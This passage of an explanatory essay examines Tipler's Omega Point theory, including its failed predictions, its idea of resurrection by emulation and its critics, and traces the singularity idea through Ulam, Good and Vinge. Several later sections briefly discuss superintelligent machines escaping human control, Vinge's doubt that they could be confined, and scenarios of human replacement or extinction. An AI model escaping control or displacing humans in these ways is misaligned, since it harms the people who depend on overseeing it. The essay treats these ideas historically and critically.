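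Each step could be a trillion bits, or everything a civilisation would otherwise think in a century, but 144 times any finite amount is still finite. Starting earlier hardly helps, because a civilisation that begins 10¹⁸ years before the end has only about 228 halvings before it reaches the Planck time. It will have had only a finite number of thoughts by then, so the infinite remainder has to fit into the last 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

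Tipler told Horgan that nearly all the computation will take place when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, the distance light travels in one Planck time. In his view, physicists including John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt solved the problem of quantum gravity in the 1960s, and their theory lets him follow the universe to its end. Most physicists consider the problem unsolved. Even if the equations did hold that far, life would still need a physical medium for its computation. The heat would destroy all molecules long before the Planck time, so Tipler proposed storing information in waves that fill the universe. He gave no design for a computer that could run on them.

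The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that there is also a limit on how much information a region can hold, which depends on its radius and the energy inside it. A hydrogen atom, for example, could hold at most about four million bits. In 1992 the cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule argued that in a closed universe near its end, the limit depends only on the radius. Storage capacity would therefore shrink to zero, while Tipler's theory requires it to grow to infinity.

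Tipler replied, and repeated in *Genesis*, that the radius-only version of the limit assumes event horizons. He added that this version would soon contradict the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of the universe (loosely, its disorder) cannot fall. The background radiation already contains so much entropy that it would exceed the limit at an energy of about 50,000 GeV, far below the 10¹⁹ GeV where physicists expect their theories to fail. Tipler concluded that the horizons must disappear, but the contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. It might be the limit itself, which nobody has proved for space as strongly curved as this.

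### Assuming that life survives

Tipler first argued for life's survival on more general grounds. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), he and the British astrophysicist John Barrow discussed what scientists can infer from the existence of observers. Some of these inferences are uncontroversial, such as that the universe must be old enough for stars to have made carbon. Barrow and Tipler's Final Anthropic Principle goes much further, claiming that intelligent information processing must come into existence in the universe and will then never die out.

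Nothing about present observers supports the final anthropic principle's claim that intelligence, once it arises, will never die out. A universe in which intelligence flourishes for a billion years and then disappears would look exactly like ours today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the principle pure speculation, and the mathematical writer Martin Gardner renamed it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP.

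In his 1994 book, Tipler built the same idea into his equations by requiring that every possible history of the universe that contains life end in an Omega Point with life still present. Birtel (1995) conceded in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, one of the few sympathetic reviews, that this condition amounts to assuming that life continues forever. Because the equations assume eternal life, they are not evidence for it, though they can show what kind of universe it would need.

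Birtel, a mathematician at Tipler's university, defended the assumption by arguing that a universe that eventually had no intelligent life would be the strongest imaginable argument for nihilism. Teilhard had reasoned similarly when he trusted that whatever human action requires must be real. Both arguments face the same difficulty, since being depressing doesn't make a universe less likely to exist.

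Late in the book, Tipler admitted of his Omega Point theory that "the only evidence in its favour at the moment is theoretical beauty". He wrote that he did not yet believe in the Omega Point himself, though he gave the theory a very good chance of being right. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy contrasted this passage with the first page of Tipler's book, which tells bereaved readers that modern physics promises they will see their dead again. Oppy did not find the theory beautiful in the way that special relativity is, and suspected that it appeals to people mainly because it promises them what they want.

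Ellis reviewed the book for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He and Stephen Hawking had written the textbook whose theorems Tipler's appendix uses to prove that a closed universe must come to an end. In part of the review, Ellis criticises Tipler for presenting speculation as an established result, and that criticism is hard to answer. But "pseudoscience" usually means a doctrine that no observation could count against, and Tipler made testable predictions.

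### How the predictions turned out

Tipler derived several numbers from the requirement that life survive. For example, the universe had to be expanding slowly enough to collapse one day, and life had to be able to move its information out of molecules before heat destroyed them. The table compares his figures with later measurements. Particle physicists use the GeV as a unit of both mass and energy, and a proton has a mass of about one GeV. The Hubble constant is the universe's present expansion rate.

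| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant | at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | roughly 67 to 73 |
| Future expansion | slows down, then reverses | speeding up at present |

Tipler's one successful prediction was the mass of the top quark, and it was not very risky. As he noted, indirect experiments had already shown that the mass was below 200 GeV, and one collision recorded in October 1992 suggested 180 GeV. The Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN found in 2012, is much too light for his theory. He had called one group of his predictions "not very strong or useful", and hoped that his mass predictions for the two particles would be better.

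The most damaging evidence against the Omega Point came in 1998, when astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They call the unknown cause dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that pushes everything apart. A universe with a positive constant of the observed size expands forever, so it never collapses to a final point, and life cannot draw energy from the collapse. The discovery also damaged Dyson's scheme, because a constant of that size stops space from cooling below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and life could not go on cooling forever.

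Tipler told Horgan that most of his predictions had been wrong because he had put the acceleration his theory needed at the wrong time. He had "stupidly" expected it during the collapse, when a repulsive force would slow the contraction and give life time to send its signals round. He called this "the worst mistake of my life". To make it work, he had assumed an unusual link between gravity and the field that gives particles their mass, which he now describes as nonsense. The same assumption had led to his failed prediction for the Higgs boson.

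Tipler now says he could and should have predicted the present acceleration of the universe's expansion. This admission is honest, but it makes the theory look weaker. If the theory can accommodate acceleration either now or trillions of years from now, observing it now does little to confirm the theory.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, took the theory more seriously than most. *The Beginning and the End* quotes his summary of it as a class of universes that are finite in space and time but have unlimited memory, computing steps and energy. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch adopted this part of the theory because he thought physics should set no upper limit on computation. He rejected Tipler's religious conclusions and complained that exaggerated claims had led other scientists to dismiss the physics. By 2011, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, he described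 the theory as "ruled out by observation". His verdict seems fairer than Ellis's, because the 1994 version, despite its extravagant presentation, was a scientific hypothesis that failed.

Ćirković included Tipler's book in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, his guide to the scientific literature on the far future, but called it the most controversial item there and found its religious language "mostly just funny or absurd".

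### From hypothesis to proof

Tipler kept the theory after 1998 and made a much stronger claim for it. In the book he had worked out what would follow if life survived to the end of time, and he now says the known laws of physics require life to survive. He set out the argument in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, and gave Horgan a short version.

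Tipler's argument starts from Hawking's finding that black holes slowly evaporate. If a black hole evaporated completely, the information about everything that fell into it would apparently vanish, violating unitarity, the rule that quantum processes never destroy information. Tipler concludes that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating, so its expansion must stop accelerating and give way to a collapse.

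He then argues that the collapse can have no event horizons. If it had them, Bekenstein's bound would force the entropy of the universe down towards zero, which the second law forbids. But collapses without horizons are so rare among the possible ones that the probability of one occurring by chance is zero. Tipler says a chaotic system will reach such a state only if somebody steers it there, so intelligent life must be present until the end. In 2007 he wrote that the second law itself requires life to guide the universe into its final state.

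Tipler's inference from black holes to a collapsing universe is doubtful. Many physicists believe that information escapes in the radiation as a black hole evaporates, and Hawking adopted this view in 2004. If they are right, black holes can evaporate completely without violating unitarity, so preserving unitarity does not require the universe to end.

The last step of Tipler's argument is also weak. When a set of assumptions leads to a result with zero probability, scientists normally suspect that one of the assumptions is false. Tipler instead keeps them all and posits superintelligent engineers who bring the result about. Nobody has tested the second law, Bekenstein's bound or general relativity in a universe about to vanish, so it is far more likely that one of them fails there.

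Tipler says he can test the theory now. The investor Peter Thiel gave him money to build an instrument that examines the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and Tipler told Horgan that every observation had shown the signal he expected. An unusual signal in that radiation might support his account of how the universe began, but it could not show that anyone will be alive to manage how it ends.

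### Could the universe still collapse?

Deutsch assumed that the universe's expansion would keep accelerating when he called the Omega Point "ruled out by observation", and astronomers have become less sure that it will. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies and uses a regular pattern in their spacing to measure how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Its results suggest that dark energy is changing. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) cites a combined significance of 4.2 sigma from DESI and another project, the Dark Energy Survey. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy this large only about once in 40,000 tries, but particle physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

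In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) concluded that there is compelling evidence that dark energy is now decaying. But weakening dark energy need not lead to a collapse. Ngo (2026), in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, described three possible futures. If dark energy recovers its strength, the universe expands forever. If it fades almost to zero but stays positive, the expansion slows without ever quite stopping. If it becomes negative, it starts to pull instead of push, and the universe collapses.

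Several recent models favour the collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* fitted a model with a cosmological constant and an additional light particle to the Dark Energy Survey's data. The best fit had a negative constant, which leads to a big crunch. Gialamas and colleagues examined a model in which dark energy behaves somewhat like the Higgs field, and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future change to negative energy, which might eventually make the universe collapse. Ngo's example of a collapsing universe lasts about 35 billion years in total, with about 21 billion left.

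These figures depend heavily on the choice of model. The 93.8 per cent is a preference within one model and is not evidence that the model is true. Small changes within a model can also reverse the outcome. *Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies from Dark Sector Interactions* (2026) describes a universe in which dark energy passes some of its energy to dark matter, the unseen material that holds galaxies together. That universe expands forever if the strength of this exchange is 0.724, but collapses if it is 0.728. *Quintessential α-attractors, updated* (2026) reports a similar switch in another family of models, some of which collapse if the cosmological constant is even slightly below zero. Astronomers can measure only how the universe has expanded so far, and models with almost the same past can have quite different futures.

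Confirming that the universe will collapse would not be enough to support Tipler's theory, which also requires the universe to be closed, so that light can travel all the way round it. An infinite universe can also collapse if dark energy becomes negative, but light could not travel round it and it could not end in a single point. Tipler wrote that he could exclude universes with a negative cosmological constant, by arguments he promised to publish elsewhere. If he is right, *The Lifespan of our Universe* predicts a different kind of collapse from the one his theory needs.

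The collapse would also come much too soon. Tipler allowed life some 10¹⁸ years to spread, about 50 million times as long as the 21 billion that remain in Ngo's example. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, so if the universe is closed, it must be enormous. On Tipler's own figures for its curvature, light that set out at the Big Bang has covered at most 1 or 2 per cent of the distance to the far side. A signal sent today would have covered only a small part of that distance when the universe ended, and any life would be confined within horizons.

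Tipler told Horgan that he had since found a way round the timing problem. He said a mechanism in standard particle physics would let future life control the acceleration, and so fill the universe before it collapsed. But if intelligent beings can correct whatever dark energy would have done by itself, no measurement of dark energy, including DESI's, could count against the theory. It would then have lost the main thing that separated the 1994 version from pseudoscience, which is what Ellis took it to be.

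Ngo makes an argument close to Tipler's, but his does not require life, and nobody steers the collapse. He conjectures that the universe ends before even its smallest black hole has evaporated far enough to create a conflict over lost information, and he suggests ways to test this. For the black holes that astronomers have identified, that point is at least 10⁵⁸ billion years away. A crunch within the next few tens of billions of years would easily prevent the conflict, and would destroy everything in the universe, including the black holes.

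## What becomes of human beings in Tipler's future?

Tipler expected Homo sapiens to die out and machines to inherit the universe. He also promised that, just before the universe ended, the minds of the far future would bring back every human being who had ever lived. Even without his cosmology, anyone who hopes to survive death inside a computer faces the questions of whether a copy of a dead person is that person and whether a far more powerful mind would be kind.

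### The end of the species

In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler wrote that our species "must inevitably become extinct", for two reasons. First, the temperature rises without limit near his Omega Point, so no body made of atoms could survive. Second, a human brain can hold only a limited amount of information and follow only fairly simple arguments, so if knowledge is to grow forever, the most advanced minds must one day belong to another species, and later to that species' heirs. Tipler wrote that we must die, both "as individuals" and "as a species", so that civilisation can live.

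The argument from progress proves less than Tipler thought. It shows that the most intelligent minds would not be human, but humans would not have to die out for such minds to exist, just as chimpanzees did not have to die out before people could study physics. Only the heat of the collapsing universe rules out human bodies altogether.

Tipler called the death of Homo sapiens an evil "only for a limited value system", though he made an exception for the deaths of individual humans. He thought that what matters is "the fact that we think and feel", whatever kind of body we have. He compared the extinction of the species to the decline in the share of humanity that is of European descent, which he considered morally neutral. The comparison works only if machines feel as well as think, and he relied on the Turing test to show that they could. He pointed out that many European scientists once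 denied that women and people of other races were fully human, and changed their minds when these people proved able to do any intellectual task. This is a good reason not to dismiss machines too quickly, but it doesn't show that a machine that talks like a person feels anything.

### Who goes into space

Tipler thought life would have to leave the Earth, which the Sun will swallow in about seven billion years, and that machines would have to go first because a ship full of people would be enormous. He proposed a von Neumann probe, a robot with human-level intelligence that can build copies of itself. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had outlined how such a machine could work. A laser would push the probe, with its 100-gram payload, to nine-tenths of the speed of light. At the next star it would mine asteroids, copy itself and send the copies onwards. At 60 years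 for every ten light-years, the probes would cover the galaxy in about 600,000 years.

A probe could use stored genetic information to make a fertilised human egg, grow it in an artificial womb and leave robot nannies to raise the child. It could also carry people as software, and Tipler calculated that 100 grams of matter could hold a simulated city of 10,000. But the plan doesn't need people in either form. In a 1995 review of the book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Leslie noted that the machines might do all the colonising and still count, for Tipler, as persons and as our descendants. Eventually the colonists would take the Earth apart, because life uses only its outermost few kilometres and the rest could provide far more living space.

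Some readers feared that intelligent machines would turn on their makers. Tipler replied that Frankenstein's monster attacked people only after they had attacked him. He also appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the principle applies only to parties that trade. It doesn't guarantee that the stronger one will buy what it could simply take, or that the weaker one will earn enough to live on.

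### How the dead return

Tipler based the resurrection on the idea that a person is a pattern. He regarded the soul as a program that runs on the brain and stops when the brain does. If a computer later runs the same program, the person wakes up with no sense that time has passed, even after trillions of years.

The number of possible patterns is finite. Tipler showed this with Bekenstein's limit on stored information, which for a sphere is about 3 × 10⁴³ bits, multiplied by the mass inside it in kilograms and by its radius in metres. A human being weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere one metre in radius, so the limit is

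3 × 10⁴³ × 100 × 1 = 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits.

Each bit can take two values, so there are at most 2^(3 × 10⁴⁵) possible human states. This is roughly 10^(10⁴⁵), or a one followed by 10⁴⁵ zeros, and it includes every possible person at every possible moment, down to the last particle. When Tipler counted only genes and memories, he got at most about 10^(10¹⁷).

If enough traces of the dead survive, the computers of the far future can reconstruct them. If not, the computers can emulate every possible person, a method Tipler called "brute force". They could even emulate every possible version of the visible universe, which he numbered at about 10^(10¹²³), and so bring people back along with their surroundings. Since computer memory in his theory grows without limit, any finite task eventually takes up a negligible share of it.

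Memory grows roughly in inverse proportion to the time left, so there is enough to hold copies of all the possible universes only about 10^(−10¹²³) seconds before the end, which is far less than the Planck time. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had the same idea independently, thought that rougher copies would be enough. He expected our machine descendants to make them before they had filled the galaxy.

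The dead would wake in simulated bodies, perhaps aged twenty and cured of their illnesses, in a world that feels as solid as this one. Tipler promised them their pets, their ideal partners and, if they wanted, a private universe each. He estimated that a brain can store about a thousand years of experience, so anyone who wanted to keep growing after that would need extra memory or would have to merge with the mind of the Omega Point.

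Wicked people would go through purgatory first. Because human memory is finite, Tipler could treat the struggle to reform someone as a finite game like chess, in which one side may have a strategy that always wins. He couldn't work out whether the Omega Point had such a strategy. If it gave a sinner more memory and the sinner still resisted reform forever, that sinner would be in hell.

### Is the copy the person who died?

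The philosopher Antony Flew objected that a replica, however perfect, is not the original. Punishing a copy of him on Judgement Day for what the dead Flew had done, he argued, would be like punishing a man for his twin's crimes. Tipler replied that in quantum mechanics, exchanging two atoms in the same quantum state makes no observable difference to the universe. The effect appears when ordinary gases mix. Mixing a cubic metre of oxygen with a cubic metre of carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure could, in principle, light a 40-watt bulb for an hour, but mixing oxygen with oxygen yields no energy because the molecules are exactly alike. Tipler concluded that two people in the same quantum state would be the same person.

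In *Tipler*, a long critical notice on the Internet Infidels site, Oppy argued that this reply confuses two meanings of "identical", since two oxygen molecules can share every property and still be two molecules. He expected even Tipler to agree that an exact copy of him, produced by a freak of nature in a Louisiana bayou, would have no legal claim on Tipler's family and fortune. Oppy is right that the physics establishes only perfect likeness.

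Tipler had a better argument from ordinary life. The body replaces much of its matter over the years, and the brain keeps only fragments of what happens to it, so he argued that only part of a pattern connects an old woman to the girl she was. But each stage of her life also caused the next. A copy that a computer produces by running through every possibility has no causal connection to anyone who died.

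According to Tipler, Flew conceded at a colloquium at Tulane in 1990 that if exact copies really did come to exist, it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" to cover them, much as an English court had once decided that a seaplane was a ship. People alive today could then look forward to their copies' lives as they look forward to tomorrow. Tipler took this to mean that the only remaining obstacles to resurrection were physical. But extending a word is a decision about how to treat something, and it doesn't tell people who care about surviving whether they will be there.

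Oppy also denied that an emulation would be conscious, arguing that a computer can represent a person of flesh and blood in every detail without containing any flesh, blood or experience. This objection is less secure, because nobody has established whether consciousness is like a storm, which a computer can simulate without making anyone wet, or like a calculation, which a computer really performs when it simulates one.

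### Emulating everyone possible

Suppose a widow loses her husband's diary, and a machine prints every possible book of the same length. One of them matches the diary word for word. Others differ by a comma or describe a happier marriage, and she cannot tell which is accurate. It would be strange to say the machine had found the diary. In the same way, brute force would produce a man with all her husband's memories, along with vast numbers of men who remember lives he never led.

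Tipler accepted that people who had never lived in our world would be resurrected along with the dead. He believed in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so he thought these people had lived in another branch. By his standard of identity, a resurrected man who matches a dead husband is that husband, so nobody has to pick the right one from among the candidates. Oppy, in his Internet Infidels notice, saw little comfort in this for the dead man, who has no causal link to any of the candidates.

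Oppy also questioned whether the list of possible people is finite. If a person's state of mind depends partly on his surroundings and his past, a limit on the matter in his body does not limit the number of his possible states of mind. Tipler's longer list, of whole visible universes, partly meets this objection.

Reconstructing the actual past would be more convincing, because the copy's memories would then come from the person who died. Tipler thought light from the past would make this possible in a universe without horizons. In the London Review of Books, Leslie replied that scattering thoroughly scrambles much of the information that light carries, and that quantum theory may make an exact reconstruction impossible.

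### Would the far-future minds be kind?

Leslie found several motives for the resurrection in Tipler's book. The engineers of the far future might need a detailed record of the past to steer the collapsing universe, might enjoy knowing the past, or might want to make up for our present miseries. Leslie doubted the first motive because moving asteroids onto slightly different courses seemed to him a more practical way to steer.

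Tipler used game theory to explain why such beings, who might emulate us out of a thirst for knowledge, would look after us once they had learned what they wanted. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown that when selfish players expect to keep meeting, they often do best by cooperating and retaliating only against someone who has just wronged them. Without horizons, everyone in the far future would deal with everyone else infinitely many times. Tipler therefore expected them to be kind wherever kindness took few resources, and keeping humanity alive would take almost none of theirs. He noted that this fits the economist Gary Becker's definition of altruism, which is to value another person's welfare for its own sake. He concluded that if we gain eternal life, it will be because the Omega Point loves us.

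Axelrod's players can help and hurt one another, but the resurrected dead could do neither. Tipler conceded that they would have no way to "pay for or enforce" their immortality. Farmers have good reasons to be considerate to neighbours they will meet again, but those reasons do not apply to their pigs. Nor is it a motive that keeping the dead alive would take few resources, because neglecting them would take even fewer. Tipler admitted that his argument was not rigorous, and it relies in part on the decision-maker being "basically good", which is what he needed to show.

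Emulating every possible universe by brute force makes the problem worse. If an emulated person is a real person, it would re-enact every possible plague and massacre. Tipler held that these evils exist in some branch of reality anyway, that not even an omnipotent being could remove them, and that an infinite afterlife would outweigh them. Even so, a being that chose to repeat them all would give its creatures little evidence that it loved them.

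Tipler (2012) had grown more confident by the time he wrote *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, in which he claimed that science and rationality contain an ethical system that will stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". He also called the singularity good because life "of any sort" can survive only if it happens, but that life might not include any humans.

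### A theologian and a moral philosopher

The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg had influenced Tipler with his view that God's reality belongs to the future. In *Breaking a Taboo*, Pannenberg (1995) praised Tipler for taking resurrection seriously as a physicist and accused fellow theologians of "widespread cowardice" about the biblical promise. But he wondered how carbon-based creatures could return unchanged once the conditions for carbon-based life had disappeared. Tipler answered that the computer would simulate the carbon too. Pannenberg observed that Christians have a similar puzzle, since they expect the dead to rise both as themselves and completely transformed. However, he based his own hope on the resurrection of Jesus, which Tipler did not accept, and wrote that Christian hope does not depend on people moving to another physical basis.

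The British philosopher Mary Midgley was much more hostile. Her *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992) responded to Barrow and Tipler's earlier book, in which life ends by storing every possible piece of information. She asked what the information was for, since people store things in order to use them, and concluded that the real aim was to escape death. She called the belief in inevitable progress and the belief that people are computer programs "groundless superstitions". DeLashmutt's *The Techno-Theological Eschatology of Posthuman Speculative Science* similarly grouped Tipler with Kurzweil and Moravec as writers who look to information technology to overcome human and cosmic limits.

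In his 1994 book, Tipler argued that the stored information would be used to bring back the dead, which tends to support Midgley's guess about his motive. He dedicated the book to three members of his wife's family who were killed by the Nazis, and promised that their hope of resurrection would be fulfilled. His wish to undo their murders is no reason to think his theory false, but it may have made a weak argument for benevolence seem stronger to him than it was.

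### Replacement and salvation

In Tipler's future, Homo sapiens dies out and machines replace it. If the emulations are the people who died, death only interrupted their lives, and those who later merge with the Omega Point are transformed. Otherwise, individuals are replaced too. Tipler could describe the same future as humanity's extinction and its salvation because he meant the extinction of the species and the salvation of individual people.

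In Tipler's version, there would probably be an immense period in which no human beings exist. People would have to accept that loss in return for being brought back later, which depends on someone else's goodwill. Teilhard's version has no such gap, because each soul goes straight to Omega.

Even if the recovery succeeds, the people recovered lose control over their lives. In his 1989 paper, Tipler wrote that the kind of life the resurrected lead is "entirely at the discretion of the Omega Point", as is their resurrection itself. The Omega Point would decide when and in what surroundings they woke, and could choose not to resurrect anyone it judged irretrievably evil. The others might have everything they asked for, but they could do nothing if the Omega Point changed its mind.

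## How did the singularity come to mean the end of the human era?

Tipler placed the end of Homo sapiens far beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive, whereas Vinge gave the human era about thirty years. Vinge's 1993 essay combined two older ideas, a remark about the pace of technology that Ulam recorded in an obituary and Good's argument that intelligent machines would design better ones. Neither idea originally predicted disaster. The remark, as Ulam reported it, did not mention thinking machines, and Good at first believed that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive.

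### A remark in an obituary

After von Neumann died in February 1957, Ulam (1958) described his life and work for fellow mathematicians in *John von Neumann*. He recalled von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, and a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

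Ulam did not explain the word or make clear which of the two men had chosen it. To a mathematician, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. Von Neumann may have meant this, or only that the old rules would break down. The exact wording may not be significant, since Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste.

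The phrase "as we know them" leaves room for human affairs of some other kind. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without such intelligence, he wrote, people would get only a "glut of technical riches" that they never properly absorbed.

According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but afterwards he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and imminent. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps because he relied too heavily on game theory, the mathematics of strategy.

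### Good's change of mind

Alan Turing had already asked in 1951 what would become of people if machines thought better than they did. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his answer that even if people could still turn off the power, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Good, who had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, for much of the war, added the feedback process missing from Turing's warning.

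Good was describing an "explosion" by 1959, six years before his famous paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which people would hand all the problems of science over to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

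Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is more hopeful. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat attributed this view to the Cold War. He suggested that Good, who had seen computers help to defeat Germany, hoped that better thinking could save people from the arms race and their other troubles.

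Good expected ultraintelligence to follow soon after human-level intelligence. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that nobody needs a machine as clever as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. But the extra money might only make the machine think faster, without making it more intelligent. Vinge later illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

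Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" would require people to trust the machine's advice about control before they could control it. Barrat complained that writers often quote Good's passage without this condition, though Vinge included it.

In 1998 Good received an award from a society of computer engineers and supplied a biographical note, written in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat had grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil until Good's former assistant gave Barrat a copy. In the note, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He compared humanity to lemmings and thought that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He had changed his mind about politics rather than computers. Vinge had made much the same argument about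 competition five years earlier.

### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge began with four ways technology might produce a mind greater than any human one. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman themselves. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

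He thought having several routes was a reason for confidence, since only one had to succeed. But the first three, as he noted, depend largely on better hardware, so they could all fail together. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people had assumed, in which case the computers of the time might be ten billion times too weak.

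Vinge expected that, if the pessimists were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become conscious. They would probably think of this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Teilhard despised that sort of future, which Vinge saw as the alternative to the singularity.

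### Why progress would run away

Vinge compared the coming change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can simulate the possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. It could also create still more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last.

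The comparison is better evidence for faster thinking than for faster progress. An engineer can rule out many bad bridges by imagining them, but she still has to build the good one. A simulation also depends on what its designers know about the world, and some of that knowledge comes only from slow experiments. Vinge nevertheless expected that developments people had thought were a million years away would arrive within a century.

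He listed signs to look for in the meantime. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he started writing science fiction in the 1960s, new ideas seemed to take decades to spread, but by 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted this impression might just be due to his age. The final step would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters.

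### Worse than extinction

Good had called the ultraintelligent machine an invention, as if people would own it. Vinge replied that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He also doubted that people could safely confine such a mind, or give it strict rules without making it less capable than a competitor's machine.

Vinge's phrase about the end of the human era covers more than extinction. He called physical extinction one possibility, but added that it "may not be the scariest". He asked readers to think of the many ways people treat animals. He thought a superhuman civilisation would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of its devices or of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might seem very human, but be so fixed on one task that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

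These creatures need not be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing to a human being left. This would be an especially bleak kind of replacement. Vinge did not say exactly why it would be worse than extinction, but the obvious reason is that someone would have to live that way.

Vinge looked for reasons to expect superhuman intelligences to treat humans better and found only a rule he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He loved the idea but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain. Tipler's argument that the minds of the far future would look after the dead has the same weakness.

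### Amplifying people

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity, so he asked whether people could at least influence how it began. He placed his hopes in intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds. He thought this would be much easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

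Some of Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and software that would help committees think together. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else. Other proposals would have needed surgery. He estimated that a connection to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had suffered strokes. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous number of electrodes with great precision. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

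Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer path in amplifying human intelligence, but admitted he had not. One early reader warned him that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved as rivals over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. This undermines the usual assumption that the future is safer if humans themselves become superhuman.

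Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing. Tipler had required unlimited memory for the same reason, and Vinge's notes cite the book Tipler wrote with Barrow. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit the ordinary frame of good and evil, which is based on the idea of separate and lasting selves.

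### When does growth become infinite?

Some kinds of growth do have a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Let *x* be the pace of technical progress, measured per year, and let *x*₀ be its starting value. Suppose first that the pace rises in proportion to itself:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, which gives *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*).

This is exponential growth. It becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, however distant. Now suppose that the pace rises in proportion to its own square:

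d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², which gives *x* = *x*₀ / (1 − *kx*₀*t*).

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), where *x* becomes infinite. This is easier to see from 1/*x*, which falls by *k* every year. With *k* = 1 and *x*₀ = 0.1 per year, 1/*x* starts at ten and falls by one each year, so it reaches zero after ten years. The table compares this curve with an exponential one that has *k* = 0.1 and the same starting value and initial rate of increase.

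| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Growth with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.27 | 100 |

On the second curve, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Tipler fitted infinitely many thoughts into a finite time in the same way. Any exponent above one, not just two, makes *x* infinite on a definite date. For an intelligence explosion, the question is whether making AI researchers twice as capable would more than double the rate at which they improve, and continue to do so.

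No physical process can follow the second curve to its end. An infinite pace would take infinite energy, and each step would have to take no time, yet signals need time to cross a chip and factories need time to make one. The equation also keeps *k* constant, but in practice it would fall as materials ran short or the remaining problems got harder. Physicists take an infinite result as a sign that they have used an equation outside the range where it holds, and forecasters should do the same.

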